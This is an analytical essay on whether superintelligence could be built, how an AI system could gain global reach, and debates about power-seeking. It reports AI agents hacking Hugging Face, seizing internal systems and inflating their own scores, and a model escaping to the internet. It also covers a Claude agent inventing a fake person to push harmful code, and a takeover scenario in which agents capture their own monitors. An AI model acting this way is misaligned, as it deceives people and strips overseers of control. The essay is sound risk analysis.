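Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if it could no longer control them, but it withdrew this commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It argued that the world might be less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. That could well be true, but every competitor can use the same argument, and if they all do, nobody will pause. Anthropic also wants to set an example of responsible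 practice, which requires it to be among the leaders. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this encourages others to race towards superintelligence too.

A race makes superintelligence come sooner, but it isn't a precondition. A company with no rivals could still build it, though it would have less pressure to hurry.

Governments also have to allow the work. A developer cannot hide a project that uses gigawatts of power from the state it operates in, and that state can intervene quickly. In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest leading models (Council on Foreign Relations, *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*). The order restricted who could use the models and did not stop Anthropic from training more, but a government that can restrict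 use can probably also stop training.

### The pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work during 2026, which gives some evidence about whether builders stop when something alarms them.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Its agents broke into the company Hugging Face; separately, Astra looked dangerously good at hacking | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | The largest run restarted on 28 August; some small runs stayed on hold |
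| Anthropic, summer | Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests | Outside hacking tests and the riskier training tasks | Several weeks for the training tasks | Most training had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
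| Anthropic, November | No incident; the company wanted better security and alignment first | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Planned for January |

These were real sacrifices. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays" and estimates that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute of the work it monitors. But the pauses were partial. Smaller training runs and customer products continued during the first one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the company restarted its largest run ten days after announcing that the run was on hold. OpenAI released Astra less than a week after the restart.

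The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to continue. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents reached the internet, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company made repairs before restarting. In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

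Three of the four pauses came only after an incident, which is worrying because a more capable system might do something serious before anyone noticed a warning. Anthropic's response to a training error in April is a better example because it came months before the summer's incidents. Its staff found that some training had accidentally scored the model's private reasoning, which could teach the model to hide that reasoning. They froze all changes to the training tasks for about a month and rebuilt the system.

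The November delay was also preventive. It is the most expensive of the four for Anthropic, which had been on the stock market for only 11 days when it announced the decision. UA.News reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to work such as security and monitoring, and that it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects are continuing.

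Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each leading model before using it for research on more capable ones, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). If a new model arrived every two months, researchers would have to use the older one about a quarter of the time. This would slow the feedback loop a little without stopping it.

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that the length of a pause matters less than whether companies take enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard. No company is known to have lost its place near the front because of these pauses. They show that builders will stop for weeks at considerable expense, but nobody has yet tested whether a company would stop for long enough to lose that place.

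### Why weak security makes it costly to slow down later

A finished model is a file, so someone can steal it. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes. Copying it would take about four and a half hours over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second, but about six months if the computers holding it could send out only one megabit a second. This is one reason to restrict outgoing traffic, which Anthropic now blocks by default on its computing clusters.

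A bribed employee with access to the hardware could get around a limit on traffic, and so could an attacker who exploits a flaw in the software that enforces it. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model and defines five levels of security. The highest is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Reaching it would take years and require government help, according to the report.

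Theft matters most for anyone who hopes to slow down at the last moment. Christiano made this argument on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November, in an interview that Mowshowitz summarises. If a company trains a very powerful model, finds that it is dangerous and decides not to release it, there is a good chance with today's security that the model or the techniques behind it would leak or be stolen. A rival that may be less careful would then catch up, and the company would lose the lead that had allowed it to wait. Pausing before training such a model avoids this problem because only the techniques exist to be stolen.

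According to Mowshowitz's account, protecting a model from a state seems impossible once the model runs on several companies' clouds across a large share of the world's GPUs, while a model kept inside the company that developed it has at least some chance.

The argument is strong, but a state that stole a model would still need chips to use it. With few chips, it could run fewer copies and would struggle to train a successor. Stolen techniques could matter more in the long run, since they help with every later model and may fit on a few pages. In either case, good security has to be in place before a dangerous model is built, and Anthropic gave the security of its model weights as one of the main reasons for its November delay. Weak security is an enabling condition for superintelligence because it gives more groups the ability to build it and makes it harder for developers to be cautious.

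### Deterrence through sabotage

States might also stop each other from building superintelligence, as Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that no major power could accept a rival's attempt to build it alone, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it succeeded and endanger everyone if it lost control of the system. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, and expecting this should deter each state from trying.

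They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The possible responses escalate from spying to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, attacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bombing it. They think something like this balance already exists, and that states should make it more stable by saying clearly what would provoke an attack and building data centres away from cities.

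In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. A missile launch is unmistakable, while AI progress is gradual and nobody agrees which step should trigger an attack. They add that sabotage might only delay a project. Jason Ross Arnold raises the problem of detection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Satellites can detect a new data centre but not a better algorithm, so a state might miss the decisive advance or attack because of a false alarm. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without a perfectly precise threshold for attack.

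Events since then support the critics on detection. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could only guess how much of the company's acceleration came from AI, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less. Power shortages may also push developers to spread training over several sites, which would leave more targets to hit. Still, even imperfect sabotage could discourage a $200 billion project. The threat seems more likely to make a secret national project risky than to stop several private companies that all improve their models a little each month.

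### Whether superintelligence is inevitable

People often say that if one company or country doesn't build superintelligence, another will. That would make superintelligence inevitable only if nobody could remove any of the conditions below.

| Condition | Role | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Precondition with today's methods | A few manufacturers and the governments over them |
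| Electricity on a huge scale | Precondition with today's methods | Governments, grid operators and local planners |
| Data and well-scored tasks | Precondition, though developers can make substitutes | Nobody, at least not completely |
| Very large investment | Precondition for an early date | Investors |
| A capable builder that wants it | Precondition | Only all such builders together |
| Permission from a state | Precondition for large projects | Each government on its own territory |
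| Rivalry | Enabling | Governments, if they can check each other's promises |
| Weak security | Enabling | Developers, with government help |

Several of these conditions depend on a small number of people, and nothing in physics or economics forces them to cooperate. Aguirre points out that such systems are so difficult and expensive to build that not building them is, in a sense, easy. He accepts that no company or country will stop on its own, so governments would have to restrain their companies and then reach agreements with each other.

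Societies have held back technologies before. Scottish scientists produced Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1996, and Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method in 2018, but there is no confirmed case of a cloned human. Many countries ban human cloning, most scientists find it repugnant, and the risk of deformity and early death is high. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a similar taboo when he announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited. A court sent him to prison, and no rush of imitators followed.

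Human cloning is an easy case for restraint, though, because it offers little profit and no military advantage, and is clearly distinct from the rest of medicine. AI earns money at every step, and the model that writes better software this year may be a step towards superintelligence next year. Biological weapons are a harder test because they have military uses. Most states gave them up under a 1972 treaty, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. The treaty had no inspections that could have exposed it.

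AI is in some ways easier to monitor than biological weapons, since a large training run needs a great deal of power and chips from a handful of suppliers. The United States and China could therefore delay superintelligence for a long time if both wanted to. The delay probably wouldn't last forever, because cheaper training would gradually let smaller, less visible groups build equally capable systems. If governments do nothing, someone will plausibly build superintelligence, provided that current methods or their successors can produce it. It is much less plausible that nobody could prevent this in the next decade.

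## How a capable system could gain global reach

A superintelligence cut off from everything outside its own computer would have no effect on the world. Its developer, a government or the system itself must first turn its abilities into control over money, machines and people. Most of what follows applies to all three.

### Bostrom's argument from speed to dominance

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the outcome depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between the leading project and the next one. In past technology races, rivals often trailed by a few months or years. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. If the takeoff lasts days, the leader finishes before anyone else has started. If it lasts decades, several projects go through it at the same time, and if it lasts months or years, either result is possible. The extreme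 result is what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world with a single decision-making body at the top.

A simple model shows how much the speed of progress matters. Suppose the leader owns a fifth of the world's AI compute, everyone else is three months behind, and the useful work a developer gets from each chip doubles every *d* months. The leader then gets 2^(3/d) times as much work from each chip as its rivals do.

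| Doubling time | Leader's work per chip, compared with rivals | Leader's share of all AI work |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 23% |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 26% |
| 3 months | 2 times | 33% |
| 1 month | 8 times | 67% |
| 1 week | About 8,000 times | 99.95% |

Genewein and colleagues estimate that costs fall fourfold each year, which corresponds to the six-month row, where the rest of the world can still easily outmatch the leader. The leader passes half of the total only when the doubling time drops below about six weeks. Bostrom's argument therefore needs something like an intelligence explosion, but the public evidence so far shows only that the pace has roughly doubled at one company. A rival that steals the leader's methods would also shrink the three-month gap. Even a large share of AI work does not guarantee an equal share of power, because a country with mediocre AI and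 several hundred nuclear missiles is still hard to dominate.

Those who expect a fast takeoff point out that AI has passed through the human range quickly before. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Go, where within a year AI went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Go is a favourable case, though, because a program can play itself millions of times and get a clear result from every game.

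A slow takeoff would probably leave several systems in place, and each might keep the others in check, but only if they really are rivals. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has studied takeover scenarios for years, said in Patel's interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* that if developers train all their systems in ways that produce the same flaw, the systems could all take the same opportunity at once, and none would stop the others. There may also be fewer independent systems than the number of copies suggests. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their best few models, about ten minds would decide almost everything. A slow takeoff is therefore a good reason to doubt that one system will dominate the rest, but a weaker reason to expect people to stay in charge.

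### How many workers a developer could run

Part of the power of an AI developer would come from sheer numbers. The size of its workforce is roughly:

workers = (chips ÷ chips per server) × copies per server × speed × (8,760 ÷ 2,000)

Speed is how fast each copy works compared with a person. The last factor is included because a full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year.

OpenAI used about 100,000 chips to train Astra. If the same number of chips were installed in servers of eight, and each server ran 100 copies of a system at once, there would be 1.25 million copies. If each copy worked around the clock at ten times the speed of a person, together they would do the work of about 55 million full-time employees. The figures for copies and speed are only illustrative, and some less generous assumptions would make the total much smaller.

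| Assumption | Full-time workers |
|---|---|
| Every chip is busy, and copies think as economically as people | 55 million |
| Copies need ten times as much thinking per task | 5.5 million |
| Customers also use half of the chips | 2.7 million |

Even the lowest figure is about twice the number of people on active duty in the US armed forces. Nobody has to recruit, train or pay these workers, and a developer could move all of them to a new project in an afternoon.

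In his second Toronto lecture, Christiano said that in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything, BetaKit reported. The number is more plausible than it sounds. At the speeds in this example, each chip supports 125 minds working at human speed, so a billion minds would need 8 million chips, ten times what Broadcom shipped for Google in a single quarter of 2026. The claim that they would outperform the best humans at everything is much more doubtful, because current models do poorly on tests of judgement.

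All of these could write, plan, program and negotiate, but they couldn't do physical work, and they would run on computers in buildings where the owner can cut the power. They could influence anything outside those buildings only through other computers, people or machines.

### Breaking into computers

Computer intrusion is the route with the strongest evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, builds simulated networks that AI agents can attack safely. One imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, a newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

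These ranges are easier than many real targets because they had no human defenders and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. But in summer 2026, agents got into real systems too. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how OpenAI was evaluating them. According to Christiano, as reported in El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), they had effectively taken over parts of OpenAI's internal systems in less than a week and were giving themselves high scores.

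In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano called the damage from such incidents "very small-scale harms". Much greater damage is possible because many organisations share the same software and providers. In a May 2026 analysis reproduced in DebateUS's *AI Daily*, International Monetary Fund staff warn that extreme losses from a cyberattack could strain banks' funding, raise doubts about their solvency and disrupt wider markets.

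Hacking into a computer system gives the attacker information, money and the ability to disrupt things. Keeping control is harder, because the owners of a hacked power station, for example, can disconnect its computers and send people to run it by hand. Hacking alone is therefore more likely to cause a catastrophe than to give the attacker lasting power.

### Persuading and deceiving people

People control most of the things that an AI system can't reach, so the system could act on those things by persuading people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. In an earlier study, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on about 77,000 people in the UK and found that techniques that made models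 more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Nobody has shown that AI can talk ordinary people into acts like handing over a company or betraying a country, which are very different from giving a few pounds to a good cause. But a system would not need to persuade most people. If it contacted a million people and one in a thousand agreed to help, it would have a thousand helpers, many of whom might think they were working for an ordinary employer.

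Some evidence of deception also comes from outside experiments on persuasion. During an AISI test in 2026, a Claude agent tried to get harmful code into a real software project. When a human maintainer stood in the way, it invented a second person to vouch for the request, according to Christiano's account in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). Nobody had told it to do this (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). The trick was old, and a cautious maintainer could defeat it. A system that ran thousands of false identities for months, each with a consistent history, would be much harder to catch.

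### Copying itself and paying its way

A system that could copy itself onto computers its developer didn't control would be hard to switch off. AISI's RepliBench (2025) splits this ability into smaller ones, such as obtaining a model's files, renting computers, getting money and keeping a copy running. The best model tested at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the 20 types of task, and on the hardest versions of 9 of them. It had trouble with identity checks and setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now very old, and AISI later reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

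Doing the parts separately in a test is easier for a system than doing all of them in the real world while people are looking for it. Hardware is another obstacle, because the most capable models need servers full of expensive chips. An escaped copy therefore can't hide on home computers as an ordinary virus can. It would have to run in data centres, whose owners can see how much power their machines draw and who is paying for them.

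Paying for computing power might be easy if the system could do useful work. Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour and can run 125 minds at human speed. One hour of human-speed thought then costs 2.4 cents, or 24 cents if AI needs ten times as much thinking as a person. A copy that earned $5 for each hour of human-equivalent work would bring in about 20 times its rent, which could pay for more copies. Finding clients who will pay that much would be harder, since even the best agents fail most freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index. Theft would avoid the need for clients, but it attracts investigators.

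### Robots, factories and weapons

Physical force is the route to global reach with the least evidence behind it. No existing robot can do the work of a plumber or a mechanic in an unfamiliar building, and no AI system controls an army of machines.

Kokotajlo thinks that superintelligence could change this quickly. In a conversation summarised by Rodriguez, he imagines companies converting car factories to build robots, much as governments converted factories to build weapons in wartime. Until there were enough robots, superintelligent systems could coach unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones. The coaching idea is plausible because it needs no new hardware, and it would quickly make a system that can't do physical work itself more valuable.

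The wartime comparison also gives an idea of the delay. Ford started building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and, even with the support of a government at war, did not reach one bomber an hour until 1944. Better planning would presumably have saved some of that time, but not the time needed to make machine tools and pour concrete.

A system might also threaten people with existing or new weapons. Shulman mentions biological weapons as a means of blackmail, and Christiano includes novel weapons among the dangers. Such a threat could work without an army, but to make the weapon the system would still need helpers or a laboratory that takes orders without checking them. Nuclear weapons are better protected. The leaders of the United States and China agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use them, though the agreement does not prevent a system from deceiving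 those humans.

### A sudden seizure

Christiano's second lecture, on 10 November 2026, combined several of these routes. It was called *Staying in control of self-improving AI*, according to the programme in AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026). His scenario starts inside an AI company and grows roughly as follows:

1. Agents cheat on the tasks their developer sets and hide it, as OpenAI's agents did, but this time they are far more capable.
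2. To avoid being caught, they take over more of the company's systems, including the ones that monitor them.
3. They spread across the internet and gain control of other companies.
4. They recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other.
5. Each gain makes the next one easier, until people can no longer reverse the process.

According to the summary that accompanies the text of Christiano's lectures, the Hugging Face attack followed nearly the same course as the start of this scenario. It did not involve agents that treated humans as obstacles or agents that wanted to take over completely. The AISI test in which Claude invented a supporter suggests that agents already treat humans as obstacles on a small scale. Whether they would ever try to take over completely depends on their motives.

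Christiano gave several reasons why it might be hard to respond by switching off all AI. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that an ordinary person might be unable to tell whether AI was causing a crisis or whether a government or technology company was abusing it. A shutdown order would then look to many people like a power grab. Anyone who gave up AI would also fall behind the companies and countries that kept it.

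Mowshowitz, who is broadly sympathetic, expects many people to doubt the step from one compromised company to a self-reinforcing process. He says the scenario could end early if the agents stopped once they had high scores or judged going further too risky, or if people noticed while they could still repair the damage. OpenAI did find and contain its agents in July, but only after the attack.

The scenario requires several steps to all happen, and so far there is evidence for only the first and part of the second. It becomes much more plausible if a single company has millions of superhuman AI workers and its rivals have nothing comparable, because the usual defenders would then be slower and fewer than the attackers. An attempt by systems of roughly today's ability would very probably fail.

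### A gradual handover

People might also lose control without a seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve human interests, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

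By their argument, ordinary corrections might also fail. Voters could normally use the state to restrain companies, but a state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has a reason to protect them. People could organise against both, but AI systems would by then produce much of the news and culture that shapes what people want. So losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep it in the others. States that depend on oil revenue are a mild example, because a government that doesn't need taxes from its citizens can more easily ignore them.

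Qureshi summarises a similar worry about a small elite with access to powerful AI. Law, elections and strikes could continue on paper but lose their force, because a threat to stop working has no effect when nobody needs the work.

Christiano used to consider a widespread handover the most likely setting for a takeover. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) describes a world in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code, conduct most trades and would fight any war. Few people understand the most important parts of this world, and AI systems are monitored mostly by other AI systems. A sudden failure could follow, but the danger is that people would already have given up the means to resist it. Christiano added that his optimistic futures also reach a point where AI systems acting together *could* take over, but only once people have good reason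 to think they would not.

This requires fast but not absurd growth. If annual AI revenue started at $10 billion and doubled every year, it would reach about $10 trillion in ten years.

A gradual handover to AI could happen without a decisive strategic advantage or superintelligence, because AI workers would only have to be cheaper than people and good enough at the job. The weakness of this argument is that people would have many years to notice and respond. Societies have redistributed income and broken up companies before, and a democracy could tax AI heavily while its citizens still had leverage. But it would have to do so early, when the benefits of adopting AI were obvious and the loss of influence was still small.

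### What human extinction would require

Extinction is a more extreme outcome than takeover, and few researchers outside the AI safety community have studied in detail how AI could cause it. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025) did so for RAND, an American research organisation, in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate damage to the climate, and looked for reasons each would fail to cause human extinction.

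The researchers thought that even a war using every nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, many of them in remote places. The researchers considered extinction extremely difficult to cause by any of these means, but they could not rule it out. They also concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause it.

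| Requirement | Does it exist in late 2026? | Does takeover need it too? |
|---|---|---|
| An aim of causing extinction | No known system has it | No |
| Control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants | Only in part: AI can break into some networks, mostly in tests | Some control, though people could provide it |
| The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing | In part: AI persuades well, but people have discovered its known deceptions | Yes, at least at first |
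| The ability to keep going without people to maintain it | No | No, if people keep working for it |

The last requirement is by far the most distant. A data centre needs constant electricity, and a power grid without crews would start to fail within days or weeks. If the system solved that problem but lost 9% of its chips to faults each year, it would have about 39% left after ten years. To replace the failed chips, it would need mines, chemical plants and chip factories, along with substitutes for the machines that only ASML can make. Robots would have to run all of this and repair each other.

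A system that wanted to survive would therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive until it had such an industry. This is reassuring about sudden extinction, but much less so about takeover. An AI system could rule through human workers for as long as it needed them, just as a dictator relies on people who repair his power stations for pay or out of fear.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

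The most thorough argument against this picture is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI will spread only as fast as institutions can adapt, and that people can stay in control of it. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they stressed in a later guide to the essay that normal technologies can have large and unpredictable effects.

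"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, building products on it and getting those products adopted. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric power because owners first had to redesign their buildings around it. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill people. A hospital can't hand its decisions to a new model every month, however well the model does on tests.

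This objection applies mainly to wide influence, which slow adoption delays. Slow adoption also delays a gradual handover of power, but it is less of an obstacle to a sudden seizure, because AI companies themselves adopt AI almost immediately. For example, Claude was leading a quarter of Anthropic's research while many hospitals still used fax machines. AI also spreads more easily than electric motors did, since it can use the software and phones that people already have.

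More fundamentally, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Like Chollet, they credit human power mostly to tools and culture rather than to the brain alone. On this view, the important factor is how much power people give AI systems. People can limit that power with restricted permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, as they already do for human employees and dangerous machines. This objection applies to both decisive strategic advantage and takeover.

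Capability and power are separate, as the example of the 55 million office workers illustrates. But the separation has to hold in practice, and in 2026 agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of environments meant to contain them. Companies also have a commercial reason to give agents more access, since an agent that can't open files or send messages isn't much use. Christiano argues that a confined system may still be dangerous if its abilities are general enough. He thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave people with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Nothing so far confirms this claim about future systems.

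Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The donation results from June 2026 are only weak evidence against the second prediction, because people who give to charity may be happy they did.

### Experiments that cannot be hurried

A related objection is that progress is limited by how long physical processes take. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of getting the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators authorised it only in December. Nearly all of that time went on trials and manufacturing. If it takes five years to find out whether a drug prevents relapse, even a brilliant researcher has to wait five years.

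Suppose a project takes two years of thinking and six rounds of experiments that last six months each. If AI made the thinking instantaneous, the project would take three years instead of five. If AI also chose better experiments, so that two rounds were enough, the project would take one year. AI could also run many experiments in parallel, given enough laboratories, and in some fields simulation can replace part of the work.

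The objection is strongest against a decisive strategic advantage that depends on new weapons or factories, because rivals would have months or years to see what was happening and catch up. It applies much less to hacking and persuasion, where an AI system can try something and get a result within minutes. An attacker may also skip the safety tests that account for much of the delay in medicine.

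### Defenders who also use AI

Defenders will have AI too, and often better AI, since developers can give it to them first. They can find flaws in their own software before attackers do, and they own the computers. Hinton doubts that this is enough. According to Egan, he told a conference in August that a defender has to stop every attack, while an attacker needs to succeed only once.

The arithmetic supports him for a single break-in. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. To bring that down to 3%, the defender has to make each attempt a hundred times less likely to work.

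Takeover is different because it requires a long series of actions, and the attacker must avoid discovery throughout. If each action has a 5% chance that somebody notices, the chance of completing 60 actions unnoticed is under 5%. Both calculations assume that attempts are independent. That assumption favors the attacker in the first case and the defender in the second, since a system that has learned to fool one monitor can probably fool others like it. Discovery also helps only if people can still act on it.

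Good defence therefore probably matters more for takeover than for wide influence, which doesn't require a break-in. It would also make a decisive strategic advantage harder to get, provided the defenders' models are not far behind the leader's. The objection fails if the defenders' AI is misaligned in the same way as the attacker's, which was Shulman's worry about rival systems.

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, applies similar doubts to military force. He takes the incidents of 2026 seriously but thinks they are unlikely to be early signs of rogue AI overthrowing governments by force. He worries more about poorly controlled AI in the armed forces, which could do enormous damage without taking over anything. Current facts support his doubts about a takeover, since armed forces still rely on people at every stage for fighting, fuel, ammunition and most vehicles,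 and keep many of their most important systems off the internet.

Cotra's version of the scenario, quoted by Steckler, depends on those facts changing. In it, AI agents first gain control of an AI company and the development of later models. They can use force only because governments and militaries may by then depend fully on such systems. A military that can still fight without AI would have little to fear from this, but a later one might be faster and cheaper and have no people who know how to run it. Refusing to build such a military would be difficult if a rival already had one.

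## Whether it would act against people, and who would hold the power

An AI system that could take over might never try. A chess program has no plans for anything outside the game. The argument that a superintelligence would be more dangerous does not assume that it would hate people or enjoy ruling them. It has three premises:

1. Any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
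2. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and continued operation, so systems with very different goals would seek the same things. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
3. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intended.

If all three hold, a superintelligence could easily end up with a goal nobody chose and good reasons to take what people need. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow quotes Bostrom's example of a system whose only goal is to calculate the digits of π. It would have reason to seek unlimited computers and energy, and it might see people as a threat to its supply.

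### Whether intelligence brings good intentions

According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence does not guarantee that a machine will act ethically, although some people hope that a sufficiently intelligent one would work out what is right and then do it. A system could understand ethics and still care only about making paperclips, just as a fraudster can know why fraud is wrong and still commit it.

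This premise concerns only which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. The philosopher Gallow points out that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have any of the countless other possible desires. He also asks why an intelligent system would need desires at all, since most technology does its job without any. That doubt is weaker now that companies train agents to pursue goals for hours or days.

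### Whether most goals make power worth seeking

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any goal-directed system would try to protect itself, keep its goals unchanged, improve itself and acquire resources. Bostrom published a similar list in 2012.

Gallow objects that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, a system whose only goal is to deliver a carton of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and collect resources on the way.

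He then works out what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were random. He gives every possible outcome an independent random value and asks how often each available option comes out best. With two options the chances are equal, whatever the options are. With three or more they can differ. If the values follow a normal distribution, the spread of an option's expected value is proportional to

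√(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the outcomes it might lead to. An option with a certain outcome scores 1, and an option with four equally likely outcomes scores 0.5. A wider spread makes an option more likely to be the best of the set, and also more likely to be the worst. If the agent has one option of the certain kind and two of the uncertain kind, it picks the certain one about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%.

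Gallow finds that a rational agent with random desires slightly favours options that leave less to chance. He also finds tendencies towards keeping its current desires and having more choices later, but none towards survival, self-improvement or resources. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

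Gallow's mathematics seems sound, but the random desires he assumes are unlike anything developers train for. An agent with such desires might value a world with 4,017 trees highly and one with 4,018 not at all. Real training targets, such as making money, proving theorems or winning at a game, are much more regular, and money and computers help with many of them. But this reply makes Bostrom's argument depend on what the system's goals are, when it was supposed to work without any knowledge of them.

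### What the theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put instrumental convergence on a formal footing in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They defined the power of a situation *s* as

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from *s* onwards, and R(s) is the reward for being in *s* now. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get, and E is the average over the goals the agent might have. Power in this sense is the ability to do well at many different goals.

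They then proved that an agent tends to have more power in situations that offer more options. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown. Shuffling the rewards among the states at random gives shutdown the highest reward only one time in ten, so a far-sighted agent would avoid shutdown the other nine times.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) raises five challenges to results like this. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) concentrates on three, the most serious of which is that training does not assign rewards at random. Thorstad uses himself as an example. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and although there are many more ways to harm her than to help her, it doesn't follow that he turned out harmless by luck.

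He also describes a trick that would defeat the theorem. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it just counts sheep. By the same counting argument, most agents would choose to count sheep. A sophisticated agent would presumably see that the sheep states are all much alike, but that would mean the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

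Thorstad's more general point is that showing power is useful doesn't show that AI systems will pursue it, let alone that they will pursue so much that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the thesis but thinks it may predict little, because we can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. He thinks it predicts more for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power. That seems right, since such an agent would no longer have to weigh a small gain against a large risk of failure. It also means that the good behaviour of weak systems is limited evidence about how strong ones would behave.

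### LeCun and the coffee robot

LeCun objects that a drive to dominate doesn't come with intelligence. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that evolution gave humans and other social animals this drive because it helped them reproduce. Machines did not evolve that way, they argued, so they will have this drive only if somebody builds it in.

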